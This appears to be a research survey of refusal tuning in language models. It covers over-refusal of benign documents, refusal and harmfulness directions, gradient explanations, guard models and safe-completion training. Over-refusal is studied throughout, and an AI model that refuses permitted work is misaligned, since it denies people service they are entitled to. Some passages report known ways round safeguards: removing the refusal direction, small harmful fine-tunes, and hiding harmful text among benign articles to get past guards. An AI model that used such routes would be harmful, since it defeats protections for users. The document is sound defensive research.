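Llama 1 became much more likely to refuse as the number of refusal examples rose from 500 to 2,000, with its criterion falling from 0.80 to −0.23. It did not get better at separating harmful documents from benign ones, as d′ went from 1.22 to 1.08. The negative d′ for news at 1,000 examples means that Llama 1 refused news articles more often than harmful documents.

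Llama 2 separated the documents better at every setting. Its d′ rose only slightly after the first 100 examples, so it seems to have learned most of the difference from those examples or from training before the experiment.

These values are only illustrative. The harmful rate averages the four tasks the model was not trained on, while the benign rate is for summaries, the task it was trained on. A proper calculation would use the same task for both. With test sets of 100 documents, each d′ also has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the small drop for Llama 1 could be chance, and even Llama 2's lead of 0.56 at 500 examples is only about two standard errors.

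### When harmful documents are rare

Test sets often contain similar numbers of harmful and benign inputs, but a typical company's documents do not. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 documents sent to a model are harmful, though the true share will vary a lot between services. Llama 2 with 500 refusal examples refused 62% of harmful inputs and 7% of safe ones. At those rates, it would correctly refuse about 6 documents and wrongly refuse about 699.

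More generally, if a share π of documents is harmful, the share of refusals that are correct is

π*H* / (π*H* + (1 − π)*F*).

In this case, only 0.9% of refusals would be correct. At the 3% refusal rate on news, the model would still wrongly refuse about 300 documents. To make as many correct refusals as wrong ones, the model could refuse only about one in 1,600 benign documents.

Refusal training didn't cause all 699 wrong refusals. With only 10 refusal examples, the model already left about 5% of the safe answers unprocessed. If refusal training caused none of that 5%, it added about 2 percentage points, or 200 wrong refusals per 10,000 documents.

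A defence can be worth having even if it causes many wrong refusals. Refusing to translate a working recipe for a weapon might prevent more harm than several hundred unnecessary refusals cause. The case for refusing looks much weaker for a burglary manual that anyone can find online. The balance also depends on what share of a service's documents are harmful. If one in ten were harmful, as might happen on a platform that attracts abuse, the same model would make about 620 correct refusals and 630 wrong ones.

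### The missing documents

The over-refusal tests described here contain many short questions that sound dangerous, but no collection of long, harmless documents about dangerous subjects, such as court records, security reports, medical case notes and histories of atrocities. These seem to be the documents that a refusal-tuned model is most likely to mistake for harmful ones. The criminal-court study mentioned earlier comes closest in subject.

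*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) comes closer in form, because it gives models a harmless question along with three, five or seven retrieved passages, some of them harmful. It counts any refusal as over-refusal because the question is legitimate. Llama 3 refused at about the same rate whichever benign passages it received, but much more often as the number of harmful passages grew. Placing one harmful passage between two benign ones doubled the rate. Supplied text can therefore trigger a refusal of a harmless question, but these results don't show whether a model can recognize that a grim text, such as an autopsy report, is harmless.

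A useful test set could pair each harmful document with a benign lookalike of the kind suggested earlier for training, and use the same instructions for both. People who work with such documents should help label them, because an outsider may not know what a normal security report contains.

The set would also have to be large. If a model refuses none of 100 benign documents, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign documents with no refusals.

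## Studies of model internals on why refusal spreads to benign inputs

Refusal training can make a model refuse harmless requests even when nearly all of its training examples show it helping. Counting refusals doesn't reveal why this happens, so several research groups have looked for the cause in the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt and in how training changes its parameters. They worked with small open models and mostly with short prompts, so their findings may not hold for long documents.

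### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called *activations*. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space and look for *directions* in that space that correlate with a behaviour, such as refusing.

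Suppose a model's activations consist of just two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for requests it refuses and (1, −1) for requests it answers. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a *refusal direction* of (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A new request with activations (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2 along this direction, which is between the average scores of 4.8 for refused requests and −0.2 for answered ones.

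*Steering* means changing the activations while the model runs. Adding the refusal direction moves the new request from (2, 1) to (5, 5), well past the average refused request. *Ablation* removes the part of the activations along that direction, which moves the request to (0.8, −0.6), where it scores 0. If the model then refuses less often, the direction has a causal effect on refusal, whereas a difference in activations between two groups of prompts shows only a correlation.

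*Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety study, credits Arditi and colleagues with showing in 2024 that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. Removing it made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse benign ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that many different directions can control refusal this way, so "the refusal direction" is a simplification.

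### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model might refuse a benign request because it mistakes it for a harmful one, or because something else in the request triggers a refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that distinguish these two causes in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with seven or eight billion parameters.

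The researchers read the activations at the last token of the user's message and at the end of the few formatting tokens that follow, which prompt the model to begin its answer. Llama 3 refused 96.0% of AdvBench requests with this formatting and only 58.9% without it.

At the end of the user's message, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and benign requests that the model went on to refuse grouped with other benign requests. At the end of the formatting, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and the same benign requests grouped with refused harmful ones. So the researchers took a harmfulness direction from the end of the message and a refusal direction from the end of the formatting. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

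Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective at causing refusals in the other two models.

To check whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, the researchers described what a user wanted and asked the model whether this could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. A model that detected harm would therefore have to say "Certainly", which expresses agreement rather than refusal. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to switch the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

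This is good causal evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's assessment of harm. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so pushing the model towards refusal could produce it whatever the model had concluded about harm. The researchers also applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect when applied only to those earlier tokens.

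If the same separation exists for documents, a model that summarizes the burglary manual may have detected the harm and carried out the task anyway. Refusal tuning would then only have to connect an existing signal to refusal, which might explain why a few hundred examples can change a model so much. But detecting harm in a text is different from determining that the task is harmful, as with the death threat translated for a court.

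None of these studies took such readings on document tasks, and it isn't obvious where in the prompt to take them. The user's message ends with the document if the instruction comes first, and with something like "in three sentences" if the instruction comes last.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept such requests, but the harmfulness readings hardly changed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) similarly links the loss of refusals after fine-tuning to drift and distortion in the activations that control refusal. Refusal tuning might likewise change when a model refuses more than it changes what the model recognizes as harmful, but neither study tested this.

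### A detector built from the harmfulness signal

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness readings to build a detector called Latent Guard. They averaged the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts at each layer, then scored new prompts by

Δ = average over layers of [cos(*h*, μ₁) − cos(*h*, μ₀)],

where *h* is the new prompt's activations at the end of the user's message, μ₁ is the harmful average and μ₀ is the harmless average. A positive score means "harmful". The main model computes these activations anyway, so the detector needs no second model.

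The table compares it with Llama Guard 3 on prompts that each main model had handled wrongly. The figures are the percentages of prompts classified correctly. "Persuasion" and "template" are types of jailbreak.

| Main model | Detector | Persuasion | Template | Benign but refused | Harmful but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
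| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard usually did better, and it classified most of the wrongly refused requests as harmless. It had an advantage, though, because some of its reference prompts came from the same collections as the test prompts.

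The detector did much worse on an OpenAI test set that is closer to document tasks. Most of the entries are not clear instructions, and the two that the researchers reproduce are hateful passages. The Qwen2 version of the detector caught 20% to 51% of the harmful entries, depending on the category. It rated an antisemitic rant about capitalism among the least harmful entries.

Adding about 50 harmful examples from the relevant category raised the detection rates to between 83% and 95%. These figures cover only harmful entries, so they don't show how many harmless passages the adjusted detector would flag. The Llama 2 version caught about 80% or more of the harmful entries in every category without adjustment. However, it wrongly flagged 65% of the safe messages in ToxicChat, a set of real user messages.

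The transfer may be poor partly because the harmfulness direction varies by subject. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. A detector for documents would probably need reference texts for each kind of harm it has to catch.

### Refusals that depend on the task

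Maskey and colleagues studied whether removing one direction could stop over-refusal across several tasks. They gave Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) short texts to translate, label by sentiment, decrypt, rephrase, or use to answer a question. They counted 48 refusals as over-refusals, though that label is disputed. All 48 came from translation and sentiment labelling, so the comparison between tasks covers only those two.

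In the middle layers, the activations grouped mainly by task. Wrongly refused requests lay close to completed requests for the same task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. The shift from completed to wrongly refused requests was small, and its direction differed by task. Correct refusals were more uniform, and a single direction described them fairly well.

The average over-refusal direction partly overlapped with the direction for correct refusals. The paper's main text gives a cosine similarity of 0.41, while an appendix using a larger set of twelve tasks gives 0.67. Removing the direction for correct refusals should therefore reduce over-refusal somewhat, but with a large loss of safety. The steering results fit this prediction:

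| Intervention | Over-refusal rate | Correct refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Removing one direction for all tasks | 25% | 20% |
| Steering matched to the task | 0% | 30% |

Removing one direction eliminated just over half of the over-refusals and more than two thirds of the correct refusals. Task-specific steering worked better, but it also eliminated more than half of the correct refusals, so a developer could hardly use it on a model that receives harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues advise using it only for tasks the developer is confident are benign.

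The steering tests give causal evidence, although the researchers ran each one only once. To find the components responsible, they also copied the output of one attention head at a time (a small part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens) from an answered prompt into a refused one. No head reversed more than 3 of 49 over-refusals, so the decision to refuse seems to depend on many parts of the model together.

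Over-refusal may be easier to correct in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 than in Llama 3.1. The best single direction captured 74.6% of the over-refusal directions in Qwen2.5 and 67.3% in Gemma 3, but 46.9% in Llama 3.1. The claim that over-refusal needs a separate fix for each task is therefore well supported only for Llama.

In the larger set, Llama 3.1 refused 24.0% of benign requests to pick out keywords but only 1.6% of those to label parts of speech. Because refusal rates can vary this much with the instruction, a developer who tests over-refusal only on summaries could miss a serious problem in another task.

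### How training on one prompt affects another

Activations describe a model at one moment. To explain how over-refusal develops, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied how a training step on one prompt changes the response to another. (They are a different group from the Lu group that built the *LongSafety* test.)

The basic calculation needs only the *gradient*, which lists how much a small change in each parameter would change some quantity. Let *g*(*x*) be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal *r* after prompt *x*. A small training step that makes the refusal more likely after *x* also changes its probability after another prompt *x*′:

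Δ log p(*r* | *x*′) ≈ η *g*(*x*′) · *g*(*x*),

where η is the step size and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose a model has two parameters. The gradient of the log-probability of refusal is (2, 1) for a request to break into a house, (1.5, 1) for a question about recovering from a break-in, and (−0.5, 1) for a cake recipe. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step on the harmful request raises the log-probability of refusing the break-in question by 0.1 × (1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 0.4. If the probability of refusing it was 10%, it is now about 15%. The probability of refusing the cake recipe doesn't change, because the dot product of its gradient with (2, 1) is zero.

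Lu and colleagues used a related but more general measure, which compares the gradients of the model's raw scores for likely first tokens. They repeated Bianchi's recipe on three base models, with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe refusals. After training, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) answered more than 90% of harmful prompts safely, and a smaller Qwen2.5 answered about 75% safely. All three models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic.

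Gradients for 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless lookalikes were highly similar from the start, and training barely changed this. The explanation predicts this result, but it is only a correlation in a small sample. Gradient similarity also shows only how strongly training on one prompt affects another, not whether refusals become more or less likely.

Harmful and benign prompts share wording, which could explain some of the similarity. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines a trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after its openly harmful words are removed, and reports that rejected benign requests had activations closer to these triggers than accepted ones did. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that stock refusal phrases in the target answers strengthen the link between surface cues and refusal, because the same phrase repeatedly follows the same cues.

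### Separating lookalikes before refusal tuning

If gradient similarity spreads refusals to benign prompts, reducing it before refusal tuning should limit the spread. Lu and colleagues added a short training stage before ordinary refusal tuning, using 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes. At a middle layer, a *contrastive loss* pulled together the activations for prompts of the same kind and pushed apart those for different kinds, while the later layers stayed fixed.

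For comparison, the researchers trained other models with the same 250 lookalikes mixed into the refusal-tuning data. The table shows percentages:

| Model | Training | OR-Bench prompts refused | OKTest prompts refused | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Refusal tuning | 28 | 25 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Lookalikes mixed in | 31 | 24 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Contrastive stage first | 17 | 14 | 81 |
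| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Refusal tuning | 66 | 13 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Lookalikes mixed in | 47 | 15 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Contrastive stage first | 29 | 6 | 94 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Refusal tuning | 41 | 11 | 93 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Lookalikes mixed in | 41 | 13 | 91 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Contrastive stage first | 15 | 8 | 91 |

(Like OR-Bench, OKTest consists of harmless prompts that sound harmful. For the smallest model, another table in the paper implies an OR-Bench refusal rate of 7% instead of 17%.)

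The contrastive stage reduced over-refusal in all three models while reducing safety little or not at all. It took less than a minute of computing time, compared with about 20 minutes for refusal tuning. Mixing in the lookalikes helped much less than in Gupta's experiment, perhaps because they made up only about 1% of the data, compared with half in Gupta's.

General ability fell somewhat. Llama 3's score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, dropped from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinary refusal-tuned model in only 46% of comparisons.

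The experiment shows that the extra stage reduces over-refusal. It gives weaker support to the gradient explanation, because the stage could also help in other ways. Gradient similarity between harmful prompts and lookalikes did fall after the stage, as predicted. Lu and colleagues also try to prove that separating activations must reduce gradient similarity, but one step is invalid: they infer that one quantity is no larger than another because both are no larger than a third. Therefore, only their measurements support the link between activations and gradients.

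Lu and colleagues also found that clustering the activations at any layer separated harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes with at most 76% accuracy. This seems to conflict with the clear harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues report, but the clustering used no labels, so it may have grouped prompts by topic or style and missed a direction that labelled examples would reveal.

### Gradients that favour refusal

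A model can still refuse benign requests that resemble harmful ones, even after training on helpful answers to them. To find out why, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, examined the gradients of Llama 2's chat version. Gradients from different harmful examples were very similar, so their effects added up, while gradients from benign examples pointed in more varied directions.

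The researchers then compared two possible answers to the same lookalike, a refusal and a helpful answer. Let *g*ᵣ and *g*ₕ be the gradients of the training loss for the refusal and the helpful answer, and let *ḡ* be the combined gradient from harmful examples. One training step on the harmful examples changes the model's preference for refusing the lookalike by about

η (*g*ᵣ − *g*ₕ) · *ḡ*.

The preference rises whenever the harmful gradient overlaps more with *g*ᵣ than with *g*ₕ. Chen and colleagues found that the overlap with *g*ᵣ is usually larger, which makes sense because refusals resemble one another whatever the question.

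They also saw harmful prompts and benign lookalikes separate around layer 13 and overlap more in later layers. They judged this from two-dimensional plots of 4,096-dimensional activations, but points that overlap in such a plot can be separate in the full space.

Their remedy, GOAL, finds the ten main directions in the harmful gradients and removes them from the updates for lookalikes. It also uses a contrastive loss. The researchers trained three chat models on 200 harmful, 200 benign and 100 lookalike prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts answered in OR-Bench-Hard, excluding those used in training:

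| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Removing directions only | Contrastive loss only | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 26.5 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 20.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 62.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 70.1 |

Safety on harmful prompts stayed about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the improvement in the Llama models came from ordinary fine-tuning on data with many lookalikes, and GOAL added another 11 to 14 points. Gemma improved only with the new methods.

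These comparisons show that each part of GOAL helps, but not that the gradient imbalance was the original cause of over-refusal. GOAL leaves the updates from harmful examples unchanged, so those updates can still push lookalikes towards refusal. Chen and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish the imbalance as the sole cause.

### Gradients in document training

The gradient account may explain how refusal tuning on documents could produce the shortcuts described earlier, such as refusing any long input. A news article that shares a harmful document's instruction, length or layout might also have a similar gradient, so refusal would spread to it. This may have happened to Llama 1, while Llama 2 may have avoided it because its representations of harmful and benign documents differed more.

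Researchers could test this before training by comparing the gradients of refusal examples with those of benign documents. A court judgment whose gradient is close to that of a harmful manual would be a good candidate for the affirmative examples or the contrastive stage. Any test of such a remedy should also check the quality of the summaries. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which examines responses to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, points out that studies of refusal directions typically measure whether a model complies, not how good its response is.

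## Comparisons with filters, safety instructions and partial answers

Refusal tuning changes the model itself, so only someone who can train the model can use this method. Other ways to handle harmful documents are to instruct the model to check a document before working on it, to screen the document or the answer with a *guard model* (a separate classifier), or to train the model to give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details.

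| Method | Who can apply it | Added cost for each document |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal tuning | Anyone who can fine-tune the model | None |
| Safety instruction | Anyone who controls the prompt | A short instruction, plus the model's reasoning |
| Guard model | Anyone who runs the service | A second model reads the document or the answer |
| Training for partial answers | Mainly the model's developer | Longer answers than a plain refusal |

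### Asking the model to check first

In one follow-up test, Chu and colleagues asked six models to translate 94 hateful texts, changing only the wording of the prompt. The normal prompt contained the text and the task. In a second version, they told the model to work step by step, first checking whether the text was a violation and then completing the task. In a third, they told it to skip the check. Human annotators judged the translations.

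With the check, the harmful response rate was below 0.05 for Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 1.000 to 0.277. Telling the models to skip the check made little difference except for GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate rose by 0.234, presumably because it had been checking some of the texts without being prompted.

The prompt instructed the models to check the text and then do the task, with no instruction to refuse. Even so, every model acted in line with its own verdict on more than 93.5% of the texts. Chu and colleagues conclude that models can already distinguish harmful from harmless content but don't always use this ability. This fits the evidence from model internals that a model can detect harm without refusing.

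The test supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that the models can recognize hateful text when a prompt tells them to look for it, but not that they can distinguish it from harmless text, because all 94 texts were harmful. Nobody measured how many benign documents the same prompt would make the models refuse. That number could be high, because the instructions in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts mainly changed how readily models refused. Asking a model to reason about a particular text might improve its judgement more than a general instruction does, but that needs testing.

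Models were also most cautious with hateful texts in the main test. A politely worded manual may be harder to recognize as malicious. The prompt asked for both a check and step-by-step work, so either could have produced some of the improvement.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's remaining failures seem to have a different cause. It still gave harmful translations of 27.7% of the texts, but its verdict and action disagreed for less than 6.5%, so it must have classified roughly a fifth of the hateful texts as acceptable. Training on more examples of such texts might fix this, but a reminder to check can't, because the model had already checked these texts and misclassified them.

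More detailed instructions may reduce both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. *Risk and Refusal* tested eight models on posts by people expressing suicidal thoughts. Telling the models what the posts expressed made them engage more, but didn't reliably make their answers safer. A protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky answers. It described how to respond at three levels of concern, including when to ask about immediate safety and when to suggest crisis services.

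These posts were requests for support, so the result may not carry over to harmful documents. Still, it suggests testing instructions that specify how to handle each kind of document, instead of only telling the model to look for harm. For example, a law firm's prompt could tell the model to translate threats in full and to summarize weapon manuals without including their methods.

### Guard models and mixed documents

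Chu and colleagues also placed guard models in front of all nine of their main models. They tested OpenAI's moderation classifier and three versions of Llama Guard on the translation task with the same 94 hateful texts. If the guard flagged an input, the main model never received it.

The guards screened each hateful text on its own, then placed among three news articles of 250 to 350 words each. The researchers also tried cutting the mixed inputs into segments of at most 300 words and screening each segment separately. These are the harmful response rates when the main model was Qwen3:

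| Guard model | Hateful text alone | Mixed with news, screened whole | Mixed with news, screened in segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.053 | 0.936 | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.000 | 0.979 | 0.170 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.000 | 0.787 | 0.032 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.011 |

Qwen3 rarely refuses to translate, so these rates are close to the share of texts that each guard missed. Three news articles were enough to make every Llama Guard version miss most of the hateful texts. Screening in segments recovered most of the loss, especially for Llama Guard 3.

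The moderation classifier's results look better than they should because the team chose the texts that this classifier had flagged. That choice almost guaranteed its perfect score on the texts alone and may partly explain its lead on the mixed inputs. Still, its detection held up on the mixed inputs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that all four guards lost at least 25 percentage points of detection. The researchers also used the same three news articles every time, and other articles might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

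Even a weak guard can be useful if the main model also refuses some harmful texts. When Llama Guard 3 screened whole mixed inputs, the harmful response rate was 0.787 for Qwen3 and 0.096 for Llama 2. If Qwen3's rate is roughly the guard's miss rate, Llama 2 gave harmful translations of about one in eight of the texts the guard missed.

In general, the share of harmful documents that lead to a harmful response is

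(share the guard misses) × (share of those that the main model processes harmfully).

If a guard misses 20% of harmful documents and a refusal-tuned model processes 38% of harmful documents, 7.6% get through both, assuming their misses are independent. More will get through if the guard and the model tend to miss the same documents, as they might if both react mostly to offensive language.

A guard that screens only the input can also block harmless tasks. If it flags a hateful post, it blocks a one-word label of the post's tone as well as a translation. Screening the answer would let the label through, but would probably still block a copy of the post with corrected capitals. Chu and colleagues tested only input screening and used no benign documents.

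### Separating dilution from length

The mixed inputs were longer than the hateful texts alone, so either their length or the harmless text could have caused the guards to fail. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), who are not the Chen group that developed GOAL, separated these explanations in *LongGuard*. They tested thirteen open guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, on inputs of 256 to 32,768 words.

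In one set of inputs, they placed a short passage among harmless Wikipedia text. In the other, they repeated a harmful passage until it filled the same length, so the input grew without becoming diluted. The table shows the average percentage of harmful inputs that the guards detected:

| Input | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage among Wikipedia text | 76.0 | 25.1 | −50.9 |
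| Harmful passage repeated | 85.4 | 67.5 | −17.9 |

Length alone accounted for about 18 points of the total loss, leaving about 33 points, or two thirds, for dilution. Chu's group saw a similar pattern in the main models, where repeating a hateful text usually had little effect but mixing it with harmless text made several models more likely to translate it.

Detection rates varied widely around the averages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard detected 84% of harmful passages in the shortest inputs and 69% in the longest. WildGuard, the classifier that did well at recognizing refusals of short questions, fell from 86% to almost zero. Part of this drop occurred because WildGuard didn't produce a verdict in the required format for 40% of the longest inputs, and the researchers counted these outputs as errors.

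To find out why dilution matters, Chen and colleagues examined six of the guards. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, a guard's attention to the harmful passage when making its decision fell by a factor of three to five. In inputs of about 8,000 words or more, hiding the Wikipedia text from the guards raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. The guards flagged only 24.0% of equally short pieces of Wikipedia text without the harmful passage, so shortening the input helped only if it kept that passage.

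Guards also detected slightly more harm when the surrounding Wikipedia text was about a similar subject. In Lu's *LongSafety* test, by contrast, related documents made the main models less safe than unrelated text did. The two tests used different tasks, but their results suggest that a guard and a main model won't always fail on the same long inputs.

### Remedies without retraining

Chen and colleagues offer two remedies that need no further training. The simpler one splits the input into segments and flags the whole input if the guard flags any segment. This works even with a guard available only through a provider's service.

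The other remedy sharpens the guard's attention, which requires access to its internals. A guard gives each token an attention score *s* and weights the token in proportion to exp(*s*/τ), where τ is normally 1. If two tokens score 2 and 1, the first gets about 2.7 times as much weight as the second. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises this to about 7.4 times. The researchers lower τ only in a few attention heads that focus on harmful passages at every length.

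The best settings depend on the input's length, so the researchers chose them on one part of their data and tested them on another. These are the averages for the six guards:

| Method | F1 score | Safe inputs wrongly flagged (%) | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 64.9 | 16.9 | 1.00 × |
| Screening in segments | 82.0 | 29.4 | 2.94 × |
| Sharpened attention | 76.4 | 21.9 | 1.76 × |

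(The F1 score combines the share of harmful inputs that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct.)

Screening in segments helped most, but it also raised the false alarm rate from about one in six safe inputs to more than one in four. Each additional segment gives the guard another chance to make a mistake, just as each token does for a model that can refuse at any token. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 47% of harmless documents with 64 segments.

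On the longest safe inputs, 512-word segments led to false alarms for 34.9% of inputs, compared with 75.5% for 64-word segments. But larger segments bring back some dilution, so a service has to trade off missed harm against false alarms.

These false alarm rates may be higher or lower than those for ordinary documents. The researchers had first removed every Wikipedia passage flagged by at least one of a set of guards, which makes their filler easier for guards to classify than a court judgment or a security report. But some of their safe passages came from XSTest and OR-Bench, whose benign prompts sound dangerous. Even with 256-word inputs and no splitting, the guards wrongly flagged 14.2% of the safe inputs.

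A service that blocked every flagged document at these rates would be unusable for many businesses. It could instead run a second check on flagged documents, such as sending the flagged segment to the main model with a safety instruction. Only a minority of documents would need this extra processing, but it would help only if the second check made different mistakes from the first.

### Training on the safety of the answer

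Refusing and complying are not the only possible responses to a document. OpenAI trains its models to give *safe completions*, which help as far as the company's safety rules allow. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. (This is a third group with a lead author named Yuan.)

They start from the claim that refusal training makes a model judge the user's request. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had that training, received two versions of a question asking for the same information about setting off fireworks material from a distance. It answered in detail when the question sounded like a technical exercise and refused when it sounded more suspicious, although any danger from the information would be the same in both cases.

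Safe-completion training begins with supervised fine-tuning. A model receives a request together with the written safety policy, reasons about the policy and writes an answer. The training example pairs this reasoning and answer with the original request, without the policy. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse, giving a reason and suggesting alternatives.

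In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* scores helpfulness and *s* scores safety, both from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high reward only if it is both safe and helpful. A refusal can earn something for helpfulness if it explains itself well or offers a useful alternative.

Applied to a request to summarize the burglary manual, the reward might look like this (the scores are invented):

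| Response | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of every step | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A description of the manual's subject and structure, without its methods | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Fu and colleagues' refusal examples had only one kind of target for a harmful document. Under this reward, the partial summary scores highest, and a sentiment label could earn nearly full marks because it is a complete answer and reveals nothing dangerous. The scoring models receive the request as well as the answer, so they could also account for what the user already had. Whether they would do so for a copy with corrected capitalization depends on how the developer writes the policy.

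The test in OpenAI's policy on crime is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not instructions. If a user states a clear intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

### What the safe-completion experiments found

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method.

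For 2,000 requests about illegal behaviour, human reviewers compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them or what OpenAI's policy said:

| Model | Answers judged safe (%) | Judged the more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled version, refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Controlled version, safe completions | 90 | 53 |
| o3 | 85 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90 | 56 |

(The helpfulness figures in each pair add up to less than 100 because of ties.)

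The researchers also used a model to grade answers to about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones, though answers to malicious requests about illegal activity became slightly less safe.

Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. This is partly due to the scale, on which a bare refusal scores lowest and a refusal that adds safety information or alternatives scores higher. The rise therefore mostly shows that the model refuses more usefully. The gains on benign and ambiguous requests were small.

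When the models gave unsafe answers, those from safe-completion models tended to be less harmful. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's method improves on its earlier refusal training for requests. But OpenAI ran the study on its own models and private data, and didn't test ordinary tasks on harmful documents. GPT-5.2, a later model in the same line, still gave harmful responses in more than a third of the tests by Chu and colleagues, although OpenAI may have meant to allow some of those responses. Training a model to give safe completions to requests therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be cautious with supplied text.

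### Leaving out the operational detail

A partial summary would be enough for some users but not others. A moderator may only need to know that a file is a three-stage burglary manual, but a detective comparing its methods with a recent break-in would need more detail.

Partial translations are more awkward because a reader who can't understand the original can't notice a missing paragraph. The model should therefore mark and explain every omission. Otherwise the answer misleads the reader, just as a translation does when it softens a threat without saying so.

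An answer can be unsafe even if it leaves out detail. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on related benign, ambiguous and malicious requests, found that some abstract answers were still unsafe and that small changes in wording could change a model's behaviour. Some models didn't recognize that a request called for limits, while others did but failed to keep to them while writing. A summary of a technical document could likewise be unsafe if it omitted all the quantities but revealed the one idea that makes a method work.

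Partial answers also vary widely in content. In *RefusalBench*, nine of eighteen models refused fewer than half of the dual-use biology requests and gave partial help with at least 10% of them. This partial help ranged from a complete procedure with a disclaimer to harmless information on a related subject. Measuring safety therefore requires reading the partial answers, not just counting them.

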